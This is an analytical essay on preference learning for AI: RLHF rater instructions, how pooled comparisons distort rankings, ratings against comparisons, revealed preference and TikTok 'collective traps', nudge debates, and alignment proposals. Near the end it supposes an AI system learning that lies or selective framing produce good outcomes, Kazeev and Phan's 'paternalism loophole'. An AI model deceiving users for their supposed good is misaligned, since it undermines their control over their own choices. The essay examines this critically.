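Kewenig and colleagues found that 40% of their participants pasted the task's wording as their prompt for the second brief. They call this overreliance on AI "in its most complete form", and point out that people did it despite a £20 bonus for each brief in the top five. But with nearly 300 people competing, an average writer could expect to win about 34p per brief, even if each task had its own top five. The people who pasted in the task may have fairly judged how much effort the brief deserved.

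An objective list theorist who values understanding could say that these people lost something whether they wanted it or not. A desire theorist would ask what they were trying to do. If they wanted only to finish, their low ratings of the questions were accurate, and the memory test measured something they didn't want. Anyone who then prefers the test to the ratings is taking a different view of these people's interests, and calling it the long-term view doesn't make it more accurate.

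The questions look better for someone who writes such briefs every week, because the extra time disappeared on the second brief while the improvement in quality remained. If that lasted, the better briefs would soon make up for the 11 minutes for a person who cares about her work, and she might be wrong by her own standards to rate the questions unhelpful. The study can't show whether it would last, because participants wrote both briefs in one session.

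A low rating looks the same from either user. The assistant could ask Ruth at the start whether she wants to get better at writing briefs or just finish this one, and follow her answer. That would be more respectful than guessing, but she would be deciding under the pressure of a deadline. Kewenig and colleagues expect that people given the option will tend to turn down a tool that feels less helpful, because its benefits appear only after the work is done.

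## Pairwise comparisons by paid raters

RLHF usually relies on pairwise comparisons by paid raters, who can choose between two answers without deciding how many stars either deserves. Someone still has to tell the raters what "better" means and turn thousands of their choices into a single score, even though the comparisons look like the simplest evidence of a preference anyone could collect.

### What OpenAI told its raters

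*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human judgments to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, favouring candidates who agreed with its own researchers on a screening test. It aimed for at least 75% agreement on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Of the 19 raters who later answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

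While the raters were labelling training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request, and that they left these to future work.

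Suppose Ruth asks for the quickest way to strip paint from an old chair. One answer gives a fast method but doesn't mention that old paint may contain lead. The other gives a slower method and warns about lead. A rater might pick the fast method under the training instructions and the slow one under the evaluation instructions, without changing her mind.

The evaluation instructions also made an exception, telling raters to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This required them to imagine being the user, a weakness that Meta's researchers hoped to avoid by using hearts.

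The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Hiring people who thought like OpenAI's researchers doesn't seem to explain this agreement, because a second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77% of the time. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. InstructGPT's success therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular tastes of 40 people, though both groups came from the same two suppliers.

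Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

Other groups of people reward different things. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly the choices in three collections of comparisons favoured various traits. The strength for politeness was 0.14 and 0.15 in two of the collections, but only 0.01 in the third, which came from a public arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Arena voters also showed little preference for less harmful answers. Most traits had similar strengths in all three collections, and the differences could come from the questions as well as the people. Still, switching collections might make a company's chatbot less polite.

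### What a forced choice leaves out

A rater who can only pick A or B can't report that both answers are useless, though some arenas do give visitors that option. Of the votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% were for "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties, so more than a third had no winner. If those voters had been forced to choose, a bad answer that beat a worse one would have been recorded as a win, just as an excellent answer would.

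OpenAI encouraged its raters to mark a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) gives some support for ignoring ties. It found that arena ties are more common on very easy questions and on questions with objective answers, and that leaving them out when ranking models improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%. But a company can correctly predict which answer will win without knowing whether either answer is good.

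A forced choice also doesn't record how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models that answer the same three questions. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B has slightly better wording on the other two, worth 0.2 points each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is better by 99.6 points overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only wins and losses can always find the best model, however many comparisons it has.

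A choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. If Ruth picks the shorter of two answers about glue, she may like short answers, or she may have noticed a mistake in the longer one. Other people's choices may show a pattern, but if the longer answers in the data also tend to contain more mistakes, the reward model may learn to reward brevity when people wanted accuracy.

### One score for many raters

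The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, s, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the scores, a computer adjusts them until the raters' choices are as probable as possible under the formula. In RLHF, the reward model learns to produce these scores from the text of a question and an answer.

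The reward model is normally trained without information about who made each choice. If 60% of choices favour A over B, it will score A about 0.4 higher, whether every rater slightly prefers A but often changes her mind, or 60% of raters love A and the rest hate it.

Pooling people's choices can also change which answer comes first. Suppose five raters compare three replies to Ruth's plan to quit her job and sell stools. Reply A tells her bluntly that the plan will probably fail, B asks how many stools she has sold, and C tells her to follow her dream. Three raters rank A over B over C. The other two dislike bluntness and rank B over C over A. Each rater compares every pair.

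| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3 to 2 |
| A against C | A wins 3 to 2 |
| B against C | B wins 5 to 0 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B was chosen 7 times in total, A 6 times and C twice. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives B the highest score.

No set of scores can reproduce all three results. When every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores correctly predict each reply's total number of wins, so the reply with the most wins ranks first. Here, B's score is about 0.3 above A's, and C's is about 1.2 below A's. According to the formula, B should beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters preferred B.

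Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions she had. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by how often they win on average against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared.

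There is a case for B, although *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which presents the five-person example with colours, finds the result counter-intuitive. Nobody ranks B last, whereas two of the five raters rank A last. The choice between them depends on whether the aim is a reply that everybody can accept or the one that the majority prefers. The fifteen choices can't settle that disagreement, and a company that uses the standard formula has taken a side, perhaps without knowing it.

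C's influence is harder to defend. None of the raters ranked C first, but if they had never seen it, A would have beaten B by 3 to 2. So whether the chatbot learns to be blunt with Ruth or to ask her questions can depend on whether the company also showed its raters a flattering reply.

The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three raters who favour A pretended to like B least, B would have only 4 wins and C would have 5, so A would come first with 6. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but a political group might have one if a company trained its chatbot on public votes.

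Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues concerns a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose information about the grant wastes the time of the richer 80% of students, a loss of 1 unit of benefit each, and gives each of the other 20% a gain of 20 units. The average student gains 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A majority vote would have the same result. Counting wins differently wouldn't help, because the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is.

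### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

If comparisons only recorded preferences people already had, ratings of the same answers should agree with them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* by having people rate individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare them in pairs. They checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

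| Result for 500 pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons agree | 40.6% |
| One method gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The two methods pick opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time, but most of the disagreements involved a tie. People also disagree a lot when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and comparisons scored about 63% on the same measure, so changing the method seems to have made about as much difference as changing the person.

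The method more clearly affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each model to pick the best of 64 drafts. Human judges then decided how often the chosen drafts beat answers from an older OpenAI model.

| Reward model trained on | Gain in win rate, judged by comparisons | Gain in win rate, judged by ratings |
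|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

A company that tested the two systems with comparisons would conclude that comparisons make much better training data, but a company that tested them with ratings would see hardly any difference.

Later studies suggest that each method has its own weakness. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used AI models as judges and rewrote the losing answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the verdicts based on ratings. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges' ratings tied at least 84% of the time, but their comparisons tied at most 7% of the time. Judges who have to compare two equally good answers may choose by whatever difference they can find. Human raters may be less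 easily swayed than these models, although the paper cites evidence that people also favour assertive answers.

Differences in how people use a scale affect ratings more than comparisons. When experts rated the visual appeal of images and similar items in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one expert gave the top or bottom score 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. The experts agreed more closely when they made comparisons. But the choice of method sometimes matters little. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores on one dataset correlated at 0.85 with scores fitted to people's comparisons.

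So a company can't choose a method on accuracy alone. Tripathi and colleagues call tone a distraction, and it was one in their main test, because they had told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions. But if Ruth has just quarrelled with her sister, she may care mostly about the tone of a reply.

### Agreeing on truthfulness

Even raters who could explain every choice might mean different things by the same words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

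Most people who wanted truthfulness asked for facts or accuracy. Those who said more wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed science, and others wanted it to tell them unpopular truths and reject political correctness. These requests can conflict, since an opinion may be unpopular because experts have good reasons to reject it.

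Suppose two raters are asked to pick the more truthful of two answers about a disputed diet. One picks the answer that reports what most nutritionists think, and the other picks the one that gives the dissenters equal space. Both have followed the instructions. With one vote for each answer, the reward model learns to score them as equally truthful, even though each rater thinks one is more truthful than the other.

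People disagreed more openly about other traits. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. The survey question had invited people to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, and many distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. Raters can't express that distinction in a single comparison.

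Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the definitions of truthfulness without counting them, so we don't know how common each one is. The answers averaged only 40 words, so someone who mentioned experts might also have wanted to hear from dissenters without saying so. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately. These limits affect the percentages more than the main finding, which requires only that some people mean incompatible things by "truthful".

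Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go further and argue that chatbots still make things up because current methods fail to identify what people want. That seems doubtful, because a company can know that its users want accurate answers without knowing how to build a chatbot that always gives them.

### What better statistics can repair

A statistician could reply that these are ordinary measurement flaws. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider the reply that researchers already have the tools they need, such as models that account for each rater's habits and each item's difficulty. Much of this reply is right.

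The damage from pooling is sometimes small. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters' opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every answer, standard training ranks answers by their average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on how bad the Borda winner can be under a different assumption, that each person's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The limit depends on β, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in benefit. The best answer is at most about 1.7 times as good on average as the Borda winner when β is 2, but could be up to 25 times as good when β is 10. The guarantee is weaker for people who choose more reliably, because someone who always picks her favourite makes none of the occasional slips that would show she hardly cares.

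Researchers can also change the voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that giving some comparisons more weight in the Bradley-Terry fit makes it respect majorities. It also cites a result that standard training already does so if only one person labels each comparison, which was mostly how OpenAI's raters worked. A company can therefore make reply A come first, but these results don't establish whether Ruth should get the reply that most raters prefer or the one that nobody hates.

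Missing information about the strength of preferences can also be partly recovered. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. Each judgment took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on which answer people preferred.

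However, one rater may name large sums for everything and another small ones, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's figures by how much they vary. This treats everyone's feelings as having the same range. If low-income students have more at stake in most of their questions than richer students, the adjustment will hide that difference. Whitfill and Slocum mostly avoid weighing one person against another by treating the preference they want to recover as the developer's own.

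Statistical methods can reveal disagreements that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The researchers also trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

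This is an improvement, since the model had no record of which instructions each rater had followed. But judging answers by the bottom of the range gives the most influence to whoever likes an answer least. That makes sense for instructions on making a weapon, but with the five raters it would count heavily against reply A, which two of them rank last. Someone has to decide whether bluntness deserves the same caution as weapons.

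Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every recorded judgment reflects an underlying preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a person gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Comparisons might be steadier than these ratings. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that asking people repeatedly helps separate disagreements between people from changes in one person's judgments.

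A company that has found its inconsistent raters must decide what to do with them. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters had judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this gap as a bias towards permissiveness among the inconsistent raters, which ordinary models of noise handle badly. But someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that the stricter raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

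Their tests also can't detect a rater who consistently interprets a criterion differently from everyone else. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every consistency check. A company could find her by interviewing its raters and then write clearer instructions. For truthfulness, it would have to decide whether to tell raters to reward expert consensus, a hearing for all sides, or some mixture of the two.

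It could train different versions of the chatbot for different groups, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest, instead of choosing one definition for everybody. Ruth would then get the kind of truthfulness she asked for. But Ouyang and colleagues warn that such models might still affect the rest of society, and that somebody would have to decide whose preferences each version follows. If Ruth asks for unpopular truths about vaccines, her neighbours have an interest in what the chatbot tells her, even if they never use it.

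## Is following people's choices still the most neutral course?

With stars, hearts and pairwise comparisons, someone other than Ruth has to decide what her answers mean. Defenders of revealed preference would stop interpreting her and simply go by what she does. They can accept that this won't always give her a good evening, but they think every alternative is worse because it replaces her opinion of her own life with somebody else's.

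Part of their case is John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Ruth knows that she has had a hard day, that she has seen enough woodworking lessons for one week, and that the feud gives her something to talk about with her sister. Nobody at the video app knows any of this, but all of it affects what she clicks on.

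Behaviour also has practical advantages over what people say. Edelman (2021) sets them out fairly in a draft essay that goes on to criticise revealed preference. Anyone can check what people bought or watched. People can't choose everything they say they want, so their choices show their priorities. They often choose in private, where they have less reason to impress anyone. Faking choices also takes effort, since someone who wants their records to show a love of opera has to spend hours watching it.

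Defenders of following choices also worry about power. If Ruth misjudges her evening, she loses one evening and can choose differently tomorrow, but a company that misjudges what is good for people makes the same mistake for everyone who uses its product. They say that an engineer who follows choices passes no judgment on how anyone should live, whereas one who trains a system on judgments of people's interests is being paternalistic toward a billion people.

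The comparison of mistakes is the hardest part of this defence to answer. How much of the rest is right depends on why choices are supposed to matter, and defenders tend to conflate three reasons.

### Three reasons to follow a choice

One argument for following Ruth's choices is that getting what she chooses is what makes her life go well. This is a desire theory, and a company that trains on clicks because of it sides against hedonists and objective list theorists. The theory may be true, but relying on it is not neutral. It also gives an engineer little guidance on its own, because Ruth chose the feud clip and also chose to type "woodworking lessons".

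A more modest reason to follow Ruth's choices is that they are the best evidence of what is good for her, whatever that turns out to be. Even an objective list theorist could accept this, on the grounds that people are usually better than strangers at finding the friendships and projects that suit them. But a record of choices can only be good evidence of something in particular. A hedonist would check Ruth's clicks against her enjoyment, and an objective list theorist against what she learned or whom she saw, so they might disagree about when to trust her clicks. This reason isn't neutral either, then, though people can at least test it once they have said what they are testing for.

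The last reason is that Ruth is entitled to run her own life, even if she runs it badly. Evidence about her welfare can't refute this, because it isn't a claim about her welfare. It is a widely shared value, and the argument that no signal is value-neutral doesn't refute it either. A company could say that it follows people's choices out of respect for them, and the only objection would be that this is a moral view rather than a neutral one.

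Respect for people's choices may not be a reason to train on engagement, however. Suppose a waiter notices Ruth glancing at the cakes and brings her a slice every day without asking. He has used her behaviour, but he hasn't respected a decision, because she never made one. Similarly, when she clicks on a clip, she is only deciding to watch it. She may not know that the app also uses her click to decide what to show her next month. Respect for her decisions seems to favour instructions and settings over clicks.

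A defender could reply that the user knows roughly how such apps work and keeps coming back, which is some evidence of consent. The evidence is stronger if she understands the system and has alternatives.

### What students would pay to keep TikTok, and to lose it

Choices involving money are supposed to be especially trustworthy, because people have to give something up. In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues applied this kind of test to American college students' use of TikTok and Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

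The researchers first asked each user how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. She made a series of choices between keeping the account and taking a particular sum, which narrowed her price to a $20 range. If she was selected, a computer would generate an offer. If the offer was above her price, she would deactivate her account and receive the full amount. Otherwise, she would keep her account. Overstating her price could only make her miss a deal she wanted, so she had reason to answer honestly.

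The researchers then described a larger study they would run if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at her university. They asked for her price again, supposing they had also asked all the other participants to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked her to choose between leaving things as they were and having all the participants deactivate, herself included. If she wanted everyone off the app, the researchers offered her money to leave things as they were, to see how much she would turn down.

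| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum they would give up to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who preferred everyone to leave, with no payment | 60% | 46% |

The average student would have to be paid $55 to quit TikTok, but would pay $24 to have the whole group quit. Students disagreed a lot, though. Most Instagram users wanted to keep it even when choosing for everyone, but some of those who didn't felt so strongly that the average user would pay $6 to have the whole group quit.

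These choices don't make the students inconsistent. A student could have a perfectly stable ranking:

1. Nobody on campus uses TikTok.
2. Everybody uses it, including her.
3. Everybody uses it except her.

When everyone else is on the app, the user would rather stay than be the only one to leave. If she could choose for everyone, she would have nobody use it. Bursztyn and colleagues' definitions also let us put a price on being the only one to leave. The average TikTok user is already $24 worse off than she would be on a campus where nobody used it. Leaving by herself would cost her another $55, making her $79 worse off in total. The average Instagram user is $6 worse off as things stand, and leaving by herself would cost her another $53.

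In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform harms its users through their impulsive side. The students can be trapped without acting on impulse, since each of them could think carefully about TikTok, wish it would go away, and still sensibly open it again that evening. Consulting people's reflective selves helps with the bowl of chips, but it wouldn't free the students from their trap.

A company that trains on engagement would see only that people open the app. It could even raise engagement by making life worse for people who stay away. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn et al., 2026) points out that platforms already use features that widen the gap between people with and without accounts, and it recommends regulating those features. It reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a product they wished no one had.

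Social media users have no way to signal that they would stop if their friends did. In Edelman's example, Alice and her friends would all like to move to another city, but only together. Each of them stays put, and by the usual reasoning this reveals a preference for where they live. Lazar and colleagues similarly observe in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that a person may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, yet never get the chance to click on anything that would express this.

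A defender of choices can fairly answer that Bursztyn and colleagues discovered the trap by offering people another choice. Choices remain evidence, but the experiment shows that they are evidence only about the options the person had. Someone's use of TikTok is good evidence that she prefers it to being left out, but poor evidence that it has made her life better. Somebody still has to decide which options to offer before drawing conclusions from what people pick.

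Respect for individual choices also can't settle what should happen on campus. A rule that made everyone leave would give the 60% what they chose, so it needn't be paternalistic towards them. But the other 40% would lose an app they wanted to keep, and they could reasonably ask why they should give it up because of other people's fear of missing out.

The exact sums are doubtful. The campus-wide study never took place because the researchers didn't recruit two-thirds of the students on any campus, and they concede that their instructions may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment thought, on average, that the study had a 45% chance of happening, so they seem to have taken it fairly seriously. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would rather live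 in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the trap is probably less common among students in general than in the sample.

The TikTok figures also depend on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% had chosen a campus without it for four weeks. Users may find a month off with their classmates more appealing than a world without TikTok.

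The main contrast looks more reliable. Students could not state a negative price for leaving on their own, since anyone who wants to leave can do so for free, and this might have inflated the first row of the table. But when the researchers assumed that everyone who needed no payment would have paid $210 to leave, the average price was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also repeated the experiment with map apps. Students valued those less when choosing for everyone, but the value stayed well above zero, so the method doesn't make every popular app look like a trap.

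### From the cafeteria to the feed

Lawyers and economists debated whether to defer to people's choices long before anyone trained a feed on them. In the 1980s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that governments can't simply respect private preferences, because the available options help shape those preferences. People often stop wanting what they can't have, and they tend to value a thing more once the law gives it to them. So a government that claims only to follow preferences is partly following the effects of its own past decisions.

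The same problem is worse with a feed, because it sets Ruth's options many times an evening and may have created the taste for the feud that her clicks reflect.

Others doubt that preferences change so easily. *Does the Law Change Preferences?* (2021) examines the ways law is said to change what people want, and concludes that each works by changing their beliefs about the options. Someone who stops smoking after a ban may have learned how much her smoke bothered people, and still like cigarettes as much as before. The distinction between changing beliefs and changing preferences is useful for feeds too, because telling Ruth about a lesson she already had reason to want is much easier to defend than giving her a new taste.

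Sunstein later wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler. The book introduces an imaginary official called Carolyn, who runs school cafeterias and finds that she can change what pupils eat by rearranging the food. An extract in Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria* concludes that there is "no such thing as a 'neutral' design". Thaler (2008) said in *Master Class 2008* that "it's impossible not to meddle." Since Carolyn must put something first, he and Sunstein think that she may as well arrange the food to make the pupils better off, while leaving them free to take whatever they like.

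Carolyn could try to give the pupils what they would choose on their own. But if they take whichever comes first, carrots or chips, there may be nothing they would choose on their own. A video app has the same problem, because it has to put something at the top of the feed.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, and separately the economist Robert Sugden, replied that unavoidable influence isn't by itself paternalism. Everyone who lays out a cafeteria affects what people eat, but Carolyn is a paternalist only if she chooses the layout for the pupils' own good and gets her way by means other than giving them reasons. Hausman and Welch do find something paternalistic in policies that exploit people's "psychological foibles" for their benefit (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They fear that nudges may threaten a person's "control over her own choosing" (quoted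 in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*).

Sugden objects to putting the question to a planner at all. Most cafeterias have owners who arrange the food to sell it, and customers who can eat elsewhere. Neither needs an opinion about what is good for the customers. In his view, people have an interest in more opportunities to get what they are willing to pay for, even if their preferences are muddled.

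These replies refute the claim that everyone who designs anything is a paternalist. A company that maximises watch time to sell advertisements isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for Ruth's good. But it may exploit the same weaknesses that a nudger does, without the nudger's excuse of trying to help. If Ruth's control over how she chooses matters, she has as much reason to complain about the advertiser's feed as about the well-meaning one.

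Sugden's market also needs customers who can leave. Ruth can fairly easily watch videos somewhere else, but the students would have faced an average loss worth $55 if they had left TikTok by themselves. Their reason to stay was their friends, whom they wouldn't have found on a rival app.

Departing from people's choices also requires justification. Calling a choice flawed requires some standard of correctness, as Hausman (2022) observes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. A team that replaces clicks with survey ratings because clicks reflect temptation must therefore explain why giving in to temptation is a mistake. Hausman does not oppose all paternalism, though. In a 2018 paper, he considers it obvious that people often judge badly when they try to benefit themselves, and he looks for the conditions under which paternalistic policy becomes attractive (Hausman,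 2018).

Training on judgments of people's interests is not necessarily paternalistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, an act is paternalistic only if it limits a person's freedom or autonomy and does so for a particular class of reasons. A doctor who tells a patient to drink less has judged his interests without limiting his freedom or autonomy, whereas secretly watering down his whisky would limit him.

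A video app that ranks by experts' judgments of what is good for Ruth is like the doctor if its builders tell her so and let her switch to another ranking, and like the watered whisky if they do neither. The same test applies to a feed trained on clicks. If its builders picked clicks because they think impulsive evenings are good for people, and Ruth can neither see this nor change it, they have no better claim to have left her alone than builders who impose an expert ranking without telling her.

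### Standards that come with a job

If every signal rests on some value, a company could openly state what its system should aim for. Several recent proposals try to define that aim, and they differ on who should decide it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. It argues that people often construct a preference when they need one, from reasons and values that may be hard to compare, rather than consulting a stored ranking. Preferences also change over time and across contexts, so "Ruth's preferences" don't give an assistant one fixed target.

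They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would try to be a good assistant. Human jobs already work somewhat like this, in that neither the client's whims nor the professional's personal opinions determine the professional's duties to the client. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay just because the pupil wants it done, and a good accountant doesn't refuse to process a client's receipts just because the accountant disapproves of the purchases.

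One alternative to following people's choices is for everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on standards for its role. This is a good answer to the charge that engineers impose their own view of the good life, since engineers would be only one party among many. Basing standards on roles also explains why the same interference might be acceptable from a tutor and outrageous from an accountant. But the standards contain views about people's interests. A tutor's duties make sense only if learning is worth some effort, and the other stakeholders may outvote a pupil who disagrees. It is also unclear what a general assistant's role requires, because people use the same chatbot as a tutor, an accountant and a friend.

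### Teaching machines what a value is

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or has given in to pressure from her family.

The best argument Edelman and colleagues make is that someone has to choose which comparisons to put to a person, because there are infinitely many. To discover whether Ruth values integrity, a researcher might ask her about keeping a promise under pressure or telling a truth that will hurt. Only someone who already has an idea of integrity would know to ask those questions. They therefore call it a "fiction" that preferences are theory-neutral. This extends the case against neutrality to a stage before anyone has given or interpreted an answer, and it applies to every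 company that picks which pairs of replies its raters will see.

They want to replace preferences with "thick models of value", representations with enough structure to distinguish a lasting value from a fad or an addiction. In an earlier essay, Edelman builds one such model by starting from what people make a policy of paying attention to, such as looking for kind words when giving feedback, and asking why they do it. A person may speak carefully to avoid annoying her boss and so keep her job. Her reasons form a chain, and if one link breaks, she has no reason left. A person who is honest with her friends may see many separate benefits, keep discovering more, and carry on even if one turns out to be imaginary. Edelman counts only the second person's honesty as the kind of value designers should serve.

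Users would supply the values, and the model would determine what can count as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare the model to grammar, which constrains how sentences are formed but not what people use them to say, and they maintain that the model imposes no single vision of flourishing. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the model would classify some of a user's sincere statements as addictions, which grammar doesn't do. Edelman's test would also exclude the honesty of a man who is honest because he thinks honesty will save democracy, since his reasons form a chain, even though he might consider honesty his most important value.

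Much depends on what happens to the things that fail the test. If an assistant asks Ruth whether by "health" she means living as long as possible or having the energy to enjoy herself, she can correct it. Edelman also suggests that society should perhaps use taxes to discourage transactions that undermine people's values. A tax would apply even to people who reject the classification.

### A floor under people's preferences

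Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, are much less worried about overruling people. They think that even coherent, locally accepted human values often lead societies into dysfunction, so an AI that faithfully reproduced those values would reproduce the dysfunction too. They want AI developers to adopt a fixed minimum standard. The system would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that standard, it could adapt to a wide range of values.

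Kazeev and Phan measure competence by success at the user's own goal, rather than by a view of what is good for people. If Ruth asks for help with a plan to make a living selling stools, they would judge the advice by whether her business survives, not by whether she liked the advice or whether stools are worth making.

Kazeev and Phan also see a danger that most critics of flattery miss. A system that aims at good results will learn that lies can produce them. Exaggerating how well a medicine works may get a patient to keep taking it, and leaving out the encouraging figures may get Ruth to abandon a doomed business. They call this the "paternalism loophole", and they close it by requiring the system to be honest however much good a lie would do, instead of treating honesty as one more benefit to weigh against others.

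This rules out the worst kind of paternalism, but some remains. When candour and good results conflict, Kazeev and Phan allow the methods of an honest clinician, such as framing, emphasis, and the order of information. Those are close to Carolyn's methods. A chatbot that mentions the failure rate of small businesses first, because that makes Ruth more likely to keep her job, does not lie to her, but it may still threaten her control over her own choices.

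The floor itself overrides some preferences, as Kazeev and Phan admit. They defend it as what people would want from an AI on reflection, even if they reward flattery in the moment. That defence favours people's reflective preferences over their immediate ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in their model. This may be a good choice, and accuracy has the advantage that people can check it against the world. But a benchmark for accuracy can't determine whether Ruth's reflective wish for frankness should prevail on a night when she wants comfort.

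Kazeev and Phan also criticise the negotiations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, because parties who hold bad values may agree on bad standards. This could happen, but minimum standards set by developers avoid the risk only if the developers' values are better. Kazeev and Phan would need to persuade the people whose values those standards exclude that this is so.

### Guidance that people sign up for

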